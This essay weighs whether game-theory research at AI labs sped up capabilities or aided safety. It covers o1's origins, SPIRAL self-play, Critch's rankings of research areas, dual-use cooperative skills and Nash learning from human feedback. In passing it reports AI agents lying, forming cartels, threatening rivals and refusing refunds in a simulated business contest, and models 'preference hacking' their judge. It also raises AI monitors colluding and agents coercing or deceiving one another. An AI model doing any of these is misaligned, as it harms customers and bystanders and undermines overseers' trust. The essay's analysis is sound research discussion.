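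At the time, language models spent about the same small amount of computation on every word of an answer, however hard the question. In late 2021, Brown told Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that artificial general intelligence was still far off because nobody had found a general way for these models to reason. Sutskever agreed that the models needed one but thought it might not be so hard to find. Brown later learned that Sutskever and others at OpenAI had already been working on the problem with reinforcement learning.

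While still at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, Brown made the same point publicly in Imbue's interview *Noam Brown, FAIR*. He said that a general way to use extra computation when answering would bring huge gains, but that the methods used in poker and Go were "relatively domain specific". He then moved to OpenAI to look for a general method.

The result was o1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to write out its reasoning in a long chain of thought before it answers. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman recalled that Brown had talked about test-time compute in all their early meetings and kept asking why they didn't let the model think for longer. Each time they did, the results improved.

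Lightman had come to the project after spending most of two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make language models better at mathematics. A model trained with the new method beat the several specialised systems his group had built for this. When it got stuck, it also wrote that its approach was wrong and went back to try another, which he had not expected from a system that writes one word after another. The team had discussed how to build in this ability, but Brown said it appeared by itself when they let the model think for longer as a simple baseline.

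These accounts show that the idea that longer thinking improves results clearly moved from games to language models, as did Brown, who argued for it inside OpenAI. The evidence suggests that the algorithm did not. Subgame solving keeps track of every hand the opponent might hold, and in two-player hold'em there are only 1,326. Brown told Latent Space that the approach breaks down when there are many more possibilities, as in the board game Stratego, and that extending it would not produce models that write superhuman code. Nothing in the developers' accounts suggests that o1 computes equilibria or solves subgames, though outsiders can't rule out a closer connection because OpenAI has not published the full training method. The Decoder goes further than this evidence when it calls o1 "a result of this work" on test-time compute, since that leaves out the colleagues who had started from mathematics.

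### Many agents, one harder answer

Brown went on to lead OpenAI's multi-agent team, which said in its recruiting message that it wanted better reasoning. In his Stanford lecture, he gave a technical reason to use several agents. A chain of thought is serial, so a model that thinks for a week takes a week to answer. Several agents working at once can save time, although older parallel methods, such as taking the most common of many answers, use computation less efficiently.

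Brown also has a grander reason. People today can do more than Stone Age people despite being biologically similar, and he attributes this to billions of humans cooperating and competing over thousands of years. He compared present AI systems to cavemen in a Latent Space interview, and thought that billions of them could build something like a civilisation and answer questions far beyond any current model. This is close to the argument for autocurricula. But he also said that multi-agent research had been somewhat misguided because it relied too much on hand-made rules and too little on scale, and that his team was working very differently.

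In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The team's three core members said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the final push took about two months and built on the work of many colleagues. Brown gave most of the credit to Alex Wei, who had also worked on Cicero and had developed the main technique, a way to improve performance on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The model reasoned for much longer than o1. The team also scaled up parallel computation, which Brown said had "a multi-agent component", though he would not say how it worked.

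Three former medallists graded each proof and agreed that the model had solved five of the six problems correctly. It gave no answer to the sixth. Wei and Brown had spent years on a system that could only play Diplomacy, and Brown said they didn't want to do that again, so they chose techniques that OpenAI could use elsewhere.

This is the strongest part of the case for capabilities. Two veterans of Meta's game research helped produce a major advance in reasoning at another leading company, and the head of the multi-agent team said openly that the aim was better reasoning. The safety case has no equally clear example of game research changing a deployed language model. Still, the evidence for capabilities is more about people and their convictions than about theorems, and the secrecy around the multi-agent component makes its contribution hard to judge.

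Longer thinking has also made some safety work harder. Brown warned in his Stanford lecture that tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, usually use less than $100 of computation, while a determined government could easily spend $10 million. If a model can work for a month, the only sure way to learn what it does in that time is to run it for the full month.

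He also saw a benefit in developers being able to pay for an early look at an ability that costs $1 million in computation today but might cost $100 next year, which gives them time to prepare. Lightman pointed out that people can read o1's chains of thought to examine how it reached an answer. Brown recalled that AI safety researchers had welcomed Cicero's design, in which a planning system chose moves and steered what the language model wrote, because it made the program easier to control. These by-products count towards the work's net contribution, though its main purpose was to get better answers.

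### Teaching language models by making them play

A more direct way to move skills from games to language models is to train the models on games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game, all of them two-player and zero-sum. The same model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. The winning side gets a reward of 1 and the losing side gets −1. The model sees no mathematics problems during this training.

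One side often has an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe. The researchers therefore subtracted from each reward the average result for that game and side, so the models learned from doing better than expected. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing any reasoning.

The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores out of 100.

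| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Playing tic-tac-toe and small-scale poker surprisingly raised the models' scores on mathematics and science questions by ten points. Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' written reasoning. Late in training, the models worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values carried over less well, from 78% of games to 28% of solutions. They also found that training against a fixed opponent brought smaller gains because the model learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, which fits the argument for autocurricula.

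The last two models in the table improved less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason from a stronger system, gained only 1.4. The leading commercial models have had far more training of both kinds, so a ten-point gain from them seems unlikely.

Later work has raised further doubts about the result. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL with its official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. On AMC-23, a set of competition problems, the trained model scored 45%, compared with 50% for the untrained one. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same test. The commonly used version has 40 problems, so the drop amounts to two problems and the shortfall from the published score to about seven. Feng and colleagues were presenting a rival method and trained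 on two processors instead of the original eight, so their rerun doesn't refute SPIRAL, but it does suggest that the gain is fragile.

Their own method reached 60% on that test, but the model learned partly from GPT-4's judgement and not only from winning. GPT-4 read a sample of the model's reasoning and scored how general it was. It would give a low score to "I have the lowest card, so I should fold" and a high score to reasoning that listed the cases and compared their expected values.

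The most useful comparison comes from *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, autumn 2026), in which a language model wrote 26 new zero-sum games. To check each game, a second model wrote its own program from the same rules, and the researchers rejected the game if the two programs ever disagreed about the outcome. Varying the rules, board size and notation produced 336 versions. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model playing these games against itself, and its average on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5 to 62.5. Further training by self-play raised the average to 64.9.

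Of the 19.4 points gained, 17.0 came from imitating the larger model and 2.4 from self-play. The imitation stage didn't depend much on games either. When the same larger model supplied an equal amount of reasoning data unrelated to games, the average was 60.8, only 1.7 points lower. Self-play came after imitation, so it had less room to improve the model, but on these figures it looks like a modest addition to ordinary training.

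Autocurricula were meant to remove the need for people to keep designing new problems. Yet Li and colleagues note that SPIRAL and a similar project both name the supply of games as their main limit. A model seems to run out of things to learn from three small games, however good its opponent becomes. A related method uses self-play to imitate good answers and involves no games. Its gains also levelled off, after three of six rounds in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026).

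SPIRAL came mainly from universities and Sea AI Lab, a company laboratory, so its results are weak evidence of what DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI achieved. Its funders include the Cooperative AI Foundation, alongside the US defence research agency DARPA and several companies. Some of the money for research on cooperation evidently helps pay for work on competition and mathematical reasoning.

### Would reasoning models have come anyway?

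Even if game research contributed to o1, its net contribution depends on how much longer the advance would have taken without it. Several facts suggest the delay would have been short.

Reasoning models learn largely from questions whose answers a computer can check. Brown's Stanford lecture describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training favoured the better ones. Its answers grew longer as its accuracy rose, so it learned to think for longer without playing against an opponent. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 also reported that tree search, the technique behind the best Go programs, had not worked well.

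Language-model researchers had also independently found that extra computation helps. In 2022 they showed that models do better on hard problems when prompted to write out their steps. Google's Minerva model went from 33.6% to 50.3% on a mathematics test when it wrote many solutions and chose the most common answer. That method stops helping before 100 solutions, so it was no substitute for o1, but it too improved answers by using more computation.

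Any lab could draw on the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It took about 30 seconds over a move, and Brown told Sequoia Capital that it was noticeably worse than the top human players if it had to move at once. DeepMind extended this approach to mathematics with AlphaProof, which combined self-play with a language model and wrote its proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) recounts that AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. It did so in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1. AlphaGo owed little to the study of bargaining, social dilemmas or hidden information, which distinguishes the teams in this dispute. Game-theory research deserves some credit for this work too if the term covers all game-playing AI.

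Brown divides AlphaGo's development into three steps: learning from human games, adding search during play, and then improving far beyond human level through self-play. Language models have been through the first two. He told Latent Space that many people expect self-play to take them through the third, but that it has trouble outside two-player zero-sum games, including in mathematics. If he is right, self-play produced the most spectacular results in game research but has been the hardest part to transfer to language models.

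Game research may even have slowed progress for a time. Between about 2015 and 2019, reinforcement learning in games was the most fashionable part of the field. Brown recalled that after AlphaGo, many researchers wanted systems that learned from scratch and saw training on human data as impure. He thinks this is partly why they overlooked the approach that led to GPT, which depended on huge amounts of human writing.

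However, there is evidence that o1 was not obvious to everyone. Much of the work on reasoning inside OpenAI aimed to get more out of limited data, and Brown said the researchers argued about how much to invest even after the first good results. One colleague who left for a competitor before o1 came out thought OpenAI was making too much of it. When OpenAI announced the model, the competitor changed its whole research agenda. Brown had seen search transform poker and kept asking for longer thinking, so he could well have made a difference in those arguments. He is the main source for this and is describing his own success, but Lightman's account of their meetings supports him.

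The timing of the language models limits how large that difference could be. Brown believes extra thinking would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, because a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by October or November of that year he was convinced that the new approach worked. He thinks it could have come somewhat earlier. Without him it could also have come later, but Sutskever's group had been working on the problem since at least 2021, Lightman's group was working on mathematics, and DeepMind was working on AlphaProof.

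A reasonable guess is that game research brought reasoning models forward by some months, perhaps as much as a year. No document establishes this estimate, and the true figure could be close to zero. Industry labs account for only part of any speedup, because the result that convinced Brown came from a university, though Meta gave him several more years to test the idea and brought him together with Wei. Even a few months could matter if they left less time to prepare for more capable systems, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that reasoning models exist because companies studied games.

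## The middle view: the same skills can protect or harm

A researcher choosing what to work on needs to know which parts of game theory help, and a verdict on the whole field is little use for that. Critch wrote his 2020 assessment for people making this choice, and he gave very different scores to three areas that all draw on game theory:

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value |
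|---|---|---|
| **Multi-agent reinforcement learning** | 2/10 | 6/10 |
| **Agent foundations** | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| **Computational social choice** | 7/10 | 7/10 |

Agent foundations is the study of what agents are and how they make decisions. Computational social choice develops algorithms that turn individual preferences into group decisions, as a voting system does. Critch counts mechanism design as part of this field. "Educational value" is how much someone concerned about extinction would learn by working in an area, even if the results helped nobody else.

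Critch called the scores "entirely subjective", and the low ones are hard to interpret. A 2 could mean that the research has little effect, or that its large good and bad effects nearly cancel. His explanations for both low-scoring areas suggest something closer to the second.

One lab's game-theory team can work in more than one of these areas. By Critch's definitions, DeepMind's investment game, in which a system competed for people's votes, and the voting stage of the Habermas Machine both belong to social choice. The apple-gathering agents and the humanoid footballers belong to multi-agent reinforcement learning. Critch didn't score these projects, so this sorting is an inference, but a single score for the whole team would make little sense on his scale.

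### Fleets of machines, and the people they leave out

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score because he thought companies would mostly use it to deploy "fleets of rapidly interacting machines that might pose risks to human society". He expected the field to keep growing because it is a source of autocurricula. He scored its educational value higher because it lets researchers see for themselves how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well.

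He was more hopeful about research that gets separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since it could keep fleets from getting into conflicts that would harm bystanders. But he thought that even this research might help machines cooperate without people. People could then gradually lose influence, and machines better and faster at cooperating might eventually replace them.

Dafoe is much more optimistic about cooperation research, but he takes this danger seriously. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, but not necessarily anyone else. Students who share exam answers are cooperating, and so are criminals who plan a robbery together. He also accepted his interviewer's example of factory farming. People have become much better at cooperating with one another, and this has harmed pigs and cows, which can't negotiate.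 AI systems that make deals at machine speed, in their own vocabulary, could leave people in a similar position.

Critch later estimated a 35% chance that humanity will lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He saw a further 50% chance that people will die out by about 2050 after gradually handing control to machines. These are one person's guesses, and very pessimistic ones, but they help to explain his scores. If the larger danger is an economy of machines that runs well without people, research that only helps machines work together could make it worse.

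Critch's case for social choice starts from regulation. He thinks technical research reduces the risk of extinction mainly by showing that companies could meet demands that governments and the public may make. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary technique is ten years away than if it already exists.

Critch expects developers to sell powerful AI widely once they can make it do what its users want. He thinks events will then move too fast for people to follow, so society will need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. Someone has to decide what those algorithms should do when people disagree, and he thinks social choice is the most mature part of computer science that deals with such questions. He opposes leaving these questions to future AI systems, because people who haven't studied them couldn't tell whether the answers were reasonable.

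Others disagreed with Critch's ranking. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied that he would have ordered the areas differently, and found the gap between social choice and areas such as multi-agent reinforcement learning striking. He thought improving institutions was very important, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. Another reader, who had worked for a medical equipment maker, pointed out that regulators already require such companies to document how they develop products and submit to audits, and that governments could require the same of AI companies without new research. If this reader is right, Critch gives social choice too much credit, at least for this kind of oversight.

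### Four skills that work both ways

*Back-fire Risks*, part of an introductory course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, covers four dual-use skills, meaning skills that can protect or harm. The foundation funds cooperation research, and Dafoe helped to found it.

**Commitment.** Binding promises help players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but the same ability makes threats believable. Suppose A demands 4 points from B and threatens an attack that would make B lose 10 points and A lose 1. If B refuses, A would gain nothing and lose a point by attacking, so B can ignore the threat. But if A can bind itself to attack after a refusal, B would lose 10 points by refusing and only 4 by agreeing, so B hands over the 4 points, and the players' combined total stays the same.

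B could protect itself by being the first to make a binding commitment never to pay. Each side then has a reason to commit first, perhaps before it knows much about the other. If both commit, A attacks and they lose 11 points between them. The Foundation asks its students to find examples of this problem, known as a commitment race.

A credible promise can make a threat more effective. Criminals use ransomware to lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. Hammond and colleagues note that this works better if the criminals can credibly promise to restore the files after payment. They also warn that some commitments are believable only if no person can cancel them, which gives people a reason to hand decisions to AI agents.

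**Modelling other minds**, also called theory of mind, means working out what others know, want and expect. It helped both researchers in the earlier example of choosing a problem. But A also needs it to extort points from B, because A must know how much the attack would hurt B to decide how much to demand. An agent that understands what another agent believes can also choose the lie most likely to work.

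**Punishment.** Social norms depend on people's ability to punish those who break them, as the court did in the earlier example. Now suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma are two shops. Cooperating means keeping prices high, and defecting means undercutting the other shop. Without a fine, both undercut and get 1 point each. If they can fine each other 2 points for undercutting, both keep prices high and get 2 points each.

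The payoffs and the fine are the same in both stories, but in the second the shops gain at the expense of their customers, who aren't included in the table of payoffs. The Foundation acknowledges that there is no clear technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. To tell them apart, we have to ask who else the arrangement affects.

**Influence over another agent's learning.** An agent that cooperates only with agents that cooperate can teach a learning partner to cooperate, which is an example of opponent shaping. Opponent shaping could also teach the same partner to offer 80% of the gains to an agent that rejects every deal giving it less.

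The skills are also hard to separate in practice. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, points out that a threat may work better alongside an argument that helps the target justify giving in. Deception can also strengthen a threat by making the target believe it has no alternative. Coercion can work on AI agents even if they cannot suffer, because an agent trying to finish a task has reason to avoid losing the tools it needs.

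The Foundation concludes that essentially all abilities to influence others are dual-use. It advises great caution in advancing them until researchers are confident they can solve alignment, because these abilities would make a misaligned system much more dangerous.

### Developing the protective skills first

One response is differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In the usual example, the number of people who die in car crashes depends partly on whether seat belts or fast cars come first, even if the world eventually has both.

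The Foundation admits that the question of how to apply this idea to cooperative AI "does not yet have a clear answer". Protective technologies are hard to identify before the dangers appear. Before the first car crashes, few people could have foreseen how important seat belts would be.

Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin spoke about how to motivate and measure this kind of progress at a seminar in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* series in 2022. The Foundation also funds research into how far the beneficial skills can be developed separately. For now, it describes researchers in the field as weighing the risks whenever they choose a project or decide whether to publish. It recommends asking safety-minded colleagues for advice, because publication is often irreversible.

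Some technologies may be protective. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) takes up a suggestion by Dafoe and colleagues that trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations may be especially useful for honest communication. For example, an honest seller could use a reading from a tamper-proof sensor to show that the goods are sound, which a dishonest seller could not do. But even this technology has harmful uses. Reliable records of each other's sales would also help the two shops that fixed their prices.

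A member of the Foundation's staff had a different response in *Cooperative AI*, a blog post for beginners. The field's list of desirable skills had once sounded dangerous to her, and she still thought the skills could be dangerous. But she argued that people outside the field were developing them anyway, so cooperation researchers should study them and try to steer their development. If she is right, the researchers add less danger than the list suggests and deserve less credit for any benefits.

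People disagree more sharply about what AI should learn first. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe imagined two routes to AGI. AI could become superhuman at materials science while remaining an amateur at cooperation, or it could become good at cooperation first. He said some safety researchers prefer the first route because people could more easily manage a socially naive AI system, and he named Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as defending this view. Dafoe prefers the second because he thinks rapid technological change will cause disruptions that the world can't handle without better cooperation.

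Dafoe said the hypothesis that greater cooperative skill is beneficial was "probably true". He compared greater cooperative skill to global trade, which can hurt people who lose their old trading partners but eventually benefits nearly everyone. He thought collusion between AI systems was probably one of the biggest drawbacks. The comparison with trade is weak for collusion, because a person who loses a trading partner can look for another, but people may not find out that their AI monitors have colluded until it is too late.

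Recent experience suggests that even training meant to be protective can have harmful effects. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Will Anderson, 2026) reports that after Anthropic trained its Claude models to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8, which had neither kind of training, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

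Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks cooperative training has the opposite danger. Agents that learn to defer to a group may abandon their own tasks to help it, which makes large-scale collusion more likely. OpenAI believes such training contributed to its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack.

### Does better reliability make AI safer, or only earlier?

Research with no harmful uses might still not make anyone safer if companies responded by releasing products sooner. Critch and Christiano argued about this in 2020 in connection with robustness research, which tries to keep AI systems reliable when conditions differ from those in training. Critch had scored robustness research 1 out of 10.

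He assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough. If so, robustness research leads to an earlier release, but the system is no more reliable when it is released. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for example by releasing a system when its reliability and speed add up to a certain total. In that case, the research would make the released system more reliable but slower.

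Suppose a system starts with 60 points for reliability and 50 for speed, and both rise by 10 points a year. Now suppose a piece of research raises the starting reliability score by 10 points.

| Condition for release | Extra research? | Time of release | Reliability at release | Speed at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliability reaches 80** | No | 2 years | 80 | 70 |
| **Reliability reaches 80** | Yes | 1 year | 80 | 60 |
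| **Reliability plus speed reaches 150** | No | 2 years | 80 | 70 |
| **Reliability plus speed reaches 150** | Yes | 1.5 years | 85 | 65 |

If the company considers only reliability, it releases the system a year earlier and the system is no more reliable. If it adds the two scores together, it releases the system six months earlier with a reliability score 5 points higher, so users get half of the improvement.

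Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. Neither he nor Christiano offered data on how companies decide. Critch also clarified that his claim was that robustness research does little direct good for humanity in the long run, not that people should fear it because it speeds AI up.

The example leaves out what happens after release. If the system keeps improving at the same rate, its reliability two years from the start will be 90 with the research and 80 without it, whichever condition the company uses. The research therefore makes the system safer in the long run, even on Critch's assumption. The drawback is that people start using the system when it would otherwise still be in development, and society has less time to prepare. That drawback may be trivial for a navigation app, but it could outweigh the benefit if the system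 could cause a catastrophe.

Applying Critch and Christiano's arguments to game theory is an inference, because they were not discussing it in this exchange. Their arguments apply well to problems that cost the developer money. If a company is holding back a fleet of delivery robots until they stop blocking one another, research on coordination will bring the release forward.

This argument works less well for harm to outsiders. A company may lose nothing, or even profit, when its pricing agent colludes with a competitor's, so it has no reason to delay the release to fix the problem. Suppose the system in the example also has a score for resistance to collusion, which the company ignores when choosing a release date. Research that raises this score by 10 points then makes the system safer without bringing the release forward.

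Unfortunately, a company that wouldn't wait for such a fix also has little reason to adopt it unless someone else insists, such as a regulator or a large customer. Critch's argument about regulation therefore has some force here, because a regulator can more reasonably demand protection against collusion if researchers have already shown that it works.

### How the view has changed since 2020

In 2024 Critch took his position further in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, arguing that no technical advance, including one in alignment research, is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it and how. He wrote that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines" because companies quickly use them to release products.

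But Critch also argued that faster progress can sometimes make people safer. If AGI arrives late, the world may by then have built up a large amount of computing power that AGI could suddenly exploit. He was also happy that OpenAI had released GPT-4 quickly, because this helped the public come to grips with advances in AI. So an earlier release, which he had counted as a drawback in 2020, could sometimes be a benefit.

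Some readers objected that he had gone too far. One argued that making AI obedient probably helps, even if it speeds up development, provided that uncontrollable AI is much more dangerous than AI that obeys the wrong people. Another thought that demonstrations of AI's dangers and tests for dangerous abilities were overwhelmingly positive. This objection could also apply to tests such as Melting Pot and Concordia, which expose agents' failures to cooperate. However, Dafoe recommends tests of cooperative skill partly because they give researchers a target, so these tests can also speed up the development of dual-use skills.

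Stephen Casper was harsher about the safety community's record in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025). He judged that many of its investments, including capabilities research presented as safety work, had proved "doubtfully net-positive for safety at best". He did not single out game theory.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) criticises cooperative AI research for focusing mostly on designing agents or institutions that produce desirable cooperation. The paper calls for more research into why agents cooperate, and gives the example of a simulation in which an AI agent has to complete tasks to pay for its own upkeep. Developers could learn from such research which conditions lead agents to collude, but so could someone who wanted to organise a group of agents for an attack.

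## Do preference games make models safer, or only better liked?

Preference games are a good test of Casper's complaint about capabilities research presented as safety work. They are the use of game theory in AI closest to how companies train chatbots, and researchers usually describe them as a way to align models with human preferences. They fix a real flaw in ordinary RLHF, but training a model to please its judge more makes it safer only if the judge prefers safe answers.

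### Why one score per answer isn't always enough

In ordinary RLHF, developers fit a model to people's choices, and the model gives each answer a single score. It usually follows the Bradley-Terry formula, in which one answer's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time. The scores rank the answers, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C.

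Groups of people don't always have preferences of this kind. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Now take a larger group in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores rank the answers by their total wins:

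| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A wins** | – | 90% | 30% | 120 |
| **B wins** | 10% | – | 60% | 70 |
| **C wins** | 70% | 40% | – | 110 |

The fitted scores are about 0.69 for A, 0.55 for C and 0 for B. They imply that A beats B 67% of the time, A beats C 53% of the time and C beats B 63% of the time. Each figure is about 23 percentage points from the true rate, and the predicted winner is wrong in two of the three pairs. A model trained only to maximise this score will always give A, and a rival that always gives C will beat it 70% of the time.

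A Nash equilibrium avoids this weakness by mixing the answers. To find the mixture, subtract one half from each win rate to get the payoffs. A gains 0.4 against B, B gains 0.1 against C, and C gains 0.2 against A, while the losing answer loses the same amount. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities with which the model gives each answer. Each answer must have an average payoff of zero against the mixture, because otherwise a rival could profit by always giving the best one:

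- Answer A: 0.4*b* − 0.2*c* = 0, so *c* = 2*b*.
- Answer B: 0.1*c* − 0.4*a* = 0, so *c* = 4*a*.
- Answer C: 0.2*a* − 0.1*b* = 0, so *b* = 2*a*.

The probabilities add up to one, so the model gives A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7. Whatever a rival does, the model wins exactly half the time.

A has the most wins in total, but the equilibrium mixture uses it least, because A's big advantage over B matters little when rivals mostly give C. The model gives B twice as often as A, although A beats B 90% of the time. If B were a dangerous answer and A a harmless one, the crude single score would have produced the safer model. The equilibrium depends on how often each answer wins, not on how much harm a bad answer could do.

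### Nash learning from human feedback

At Google DeepMind, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned this idea into a training method. They first train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. They then look for the language model whose worst win rate against any rival is as high as possible:

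> Choose π to maximise the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′).

Here π is the model in training, and P is the win rate the preference model predicts. A rival identical to π would win half the time, so the highest possible minimum win rate for π is one half.

The preference model is most reliable on answers like those it has learned from, and a developer may also want to stay close to a starting model that is known to be safe. The researchers therefore charge each player for moving away from the starting model. The first player's payoff becomes:

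> P(π beats π′) − τ × D(π, start) + τ × D(π′, start)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two models distribute their answers, and τ sets the size of the penalty. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and the trained model gives one of them 80% of the time, D is about 0.19. With τ at 0.1, the penalty for this change equals about 2 percentage points of win rate. The game with the penalty has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

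The researchers approach that equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD. Each round has three steps:

1. Blend the current model with the starting model to make an opponent. Its probability of giving an answer is proportional to current<sup>1−ητ</sup> × start<sup>ητ</sup>, where "current" and "start" are the two models' probabilities and η is the step size.
2. Work out each answer's chance of beating an answer from this opponent.
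3. Multiply the opponent's probability of giving each answer by e<sup>η × chance of winning</sup>, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. This gives the new model.

Suppose that in the example with A, B and C, the starting model gives each answer a third of the time, η is 1 and τ is 0.1. Against the first opponent, which is the starting model, A wins 56.7% of the time, B 40% and C 53.3%, counting a match between identical answers as half a win. The new model gives A 35.5% of the time, B 30.1% and C 34.4%. So far A has gained the most, as it would under RLHF. But the next opponent gives B less often, which reduces A's lead over C in win rate from about three points to about one. By the third round, C has a higher win rate than A.

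Munos and colleagues prove that the model gets steadily closer to the equilibrium, so developers don't need to store and combine its earlier versions, which many older methods require. The proof assumes that the algorithm can adjust the probability of every possible answer separately, which nobody can do for a language model. Their practical version samples one answer from the model and one from the blended opponent, then makes the model's answer more or less likely depending on how it compares with the opponent's.

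Even in the ideal case, the guarantee can be weak. After T rounds, the distance from the equilibrium, measured by D, is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). In the paper's experiment, τ was 0.008 and training lasted 10,000 steps, which would give a limit of 12.5. The shift from 50% to 80% in the earlier example had a distance of only 0.19, so a limit of 12.5 gives very little information about how close the model is to the equilibrium.

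### What the summarisation experiment found

The researchers tested the method on summarising Reddit posts. They trained the preference model on 92,820 human comparisons, and its predictions then matched people's choices about 78% of the time, compared with 76% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. All the language models started from the same model, which had been trained to imitate example summaries. To compare two of these models, PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, judged 2,000 pairs of their summaries.

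The main difference between the Nash-style models was the opponent they faced in training:

| Opponent in training | Wins against the starting model | Wins against the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| **None (ordinary RLHF)** | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| **The model itself** | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| **Blend with 12.5% starting model** | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| **Blend with 25%** | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| **Blend with 37.5%** | 98.7% | 56.1% |
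| **Blend with 50%** | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| **Blend with 75%** | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| **The starting model only** | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The best Nash-MD model beat the RLHF model 59.8% of the time. This is a clear win in one match, but that model was the best of several blends, and the results rise and fall as the blend changes. Munos and colleagues say that they were not trying to show that their method is superior, and that the two approaches are hard to compare fairly because they learn from different kinds of judge.

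In the last row, the model that trained only to beat the starting model had the lowest win rate of all, even against the starting model. The researchers suspect "preference hacking", in which a model learns to exploit the preference model instead of writing better summaries. SPIRAL had a similar problem when a model trained against a fixed opponent.

The method has a documented link to the labs' research on games. Munos and two of his 17 co-authors, Mark Rowland and Bilal Piot, had also worked on DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego. So had Thomas Anthony, who co-wrote the game-theory team's 2022 survey. Munos's paper lists the method behind the Stratego program as related work. The three brought experience of computing equilibria to the training of language models, though these links don't show that they belonged to the game-theory team.

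### Simpler versions, and one that needs no training

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Gokul Swamy and colleagues removed the separate opponent. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization, samples several attempts at the same task and rewards each by the share of the others it beats, so an attempt that beats three of four others gets 0.75. Because the two sides of the game are identical, the researchers could prove that one model playing itself is enough.

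They call the equilibrium the minimax winner, a term from voting theory. Preference games therefore belong partly to computational social choice, which Critch rated highly, and partly to preference learning, which he rated very low. Marc Lanctot, another member of the Stratego project, co-wrote a 2025 paper that connects the Nash solution with a voting rule called the maximal lottery.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), by Corby Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft, presents an exact algorithm and a practical approximation. In the approximation, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a stronger model adds another, and an AI rater scores them all. The developer then trains the model to favour the better answer in each pair with clearly different scores, and repeats the process. In the largest original experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters reached a 33% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo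 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an AI judge compares answers. The win rate is adjusted for length because judges tend to prefer longer answers.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version from its published description. Over three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. These results are useful independent support, although each comes from a single run.

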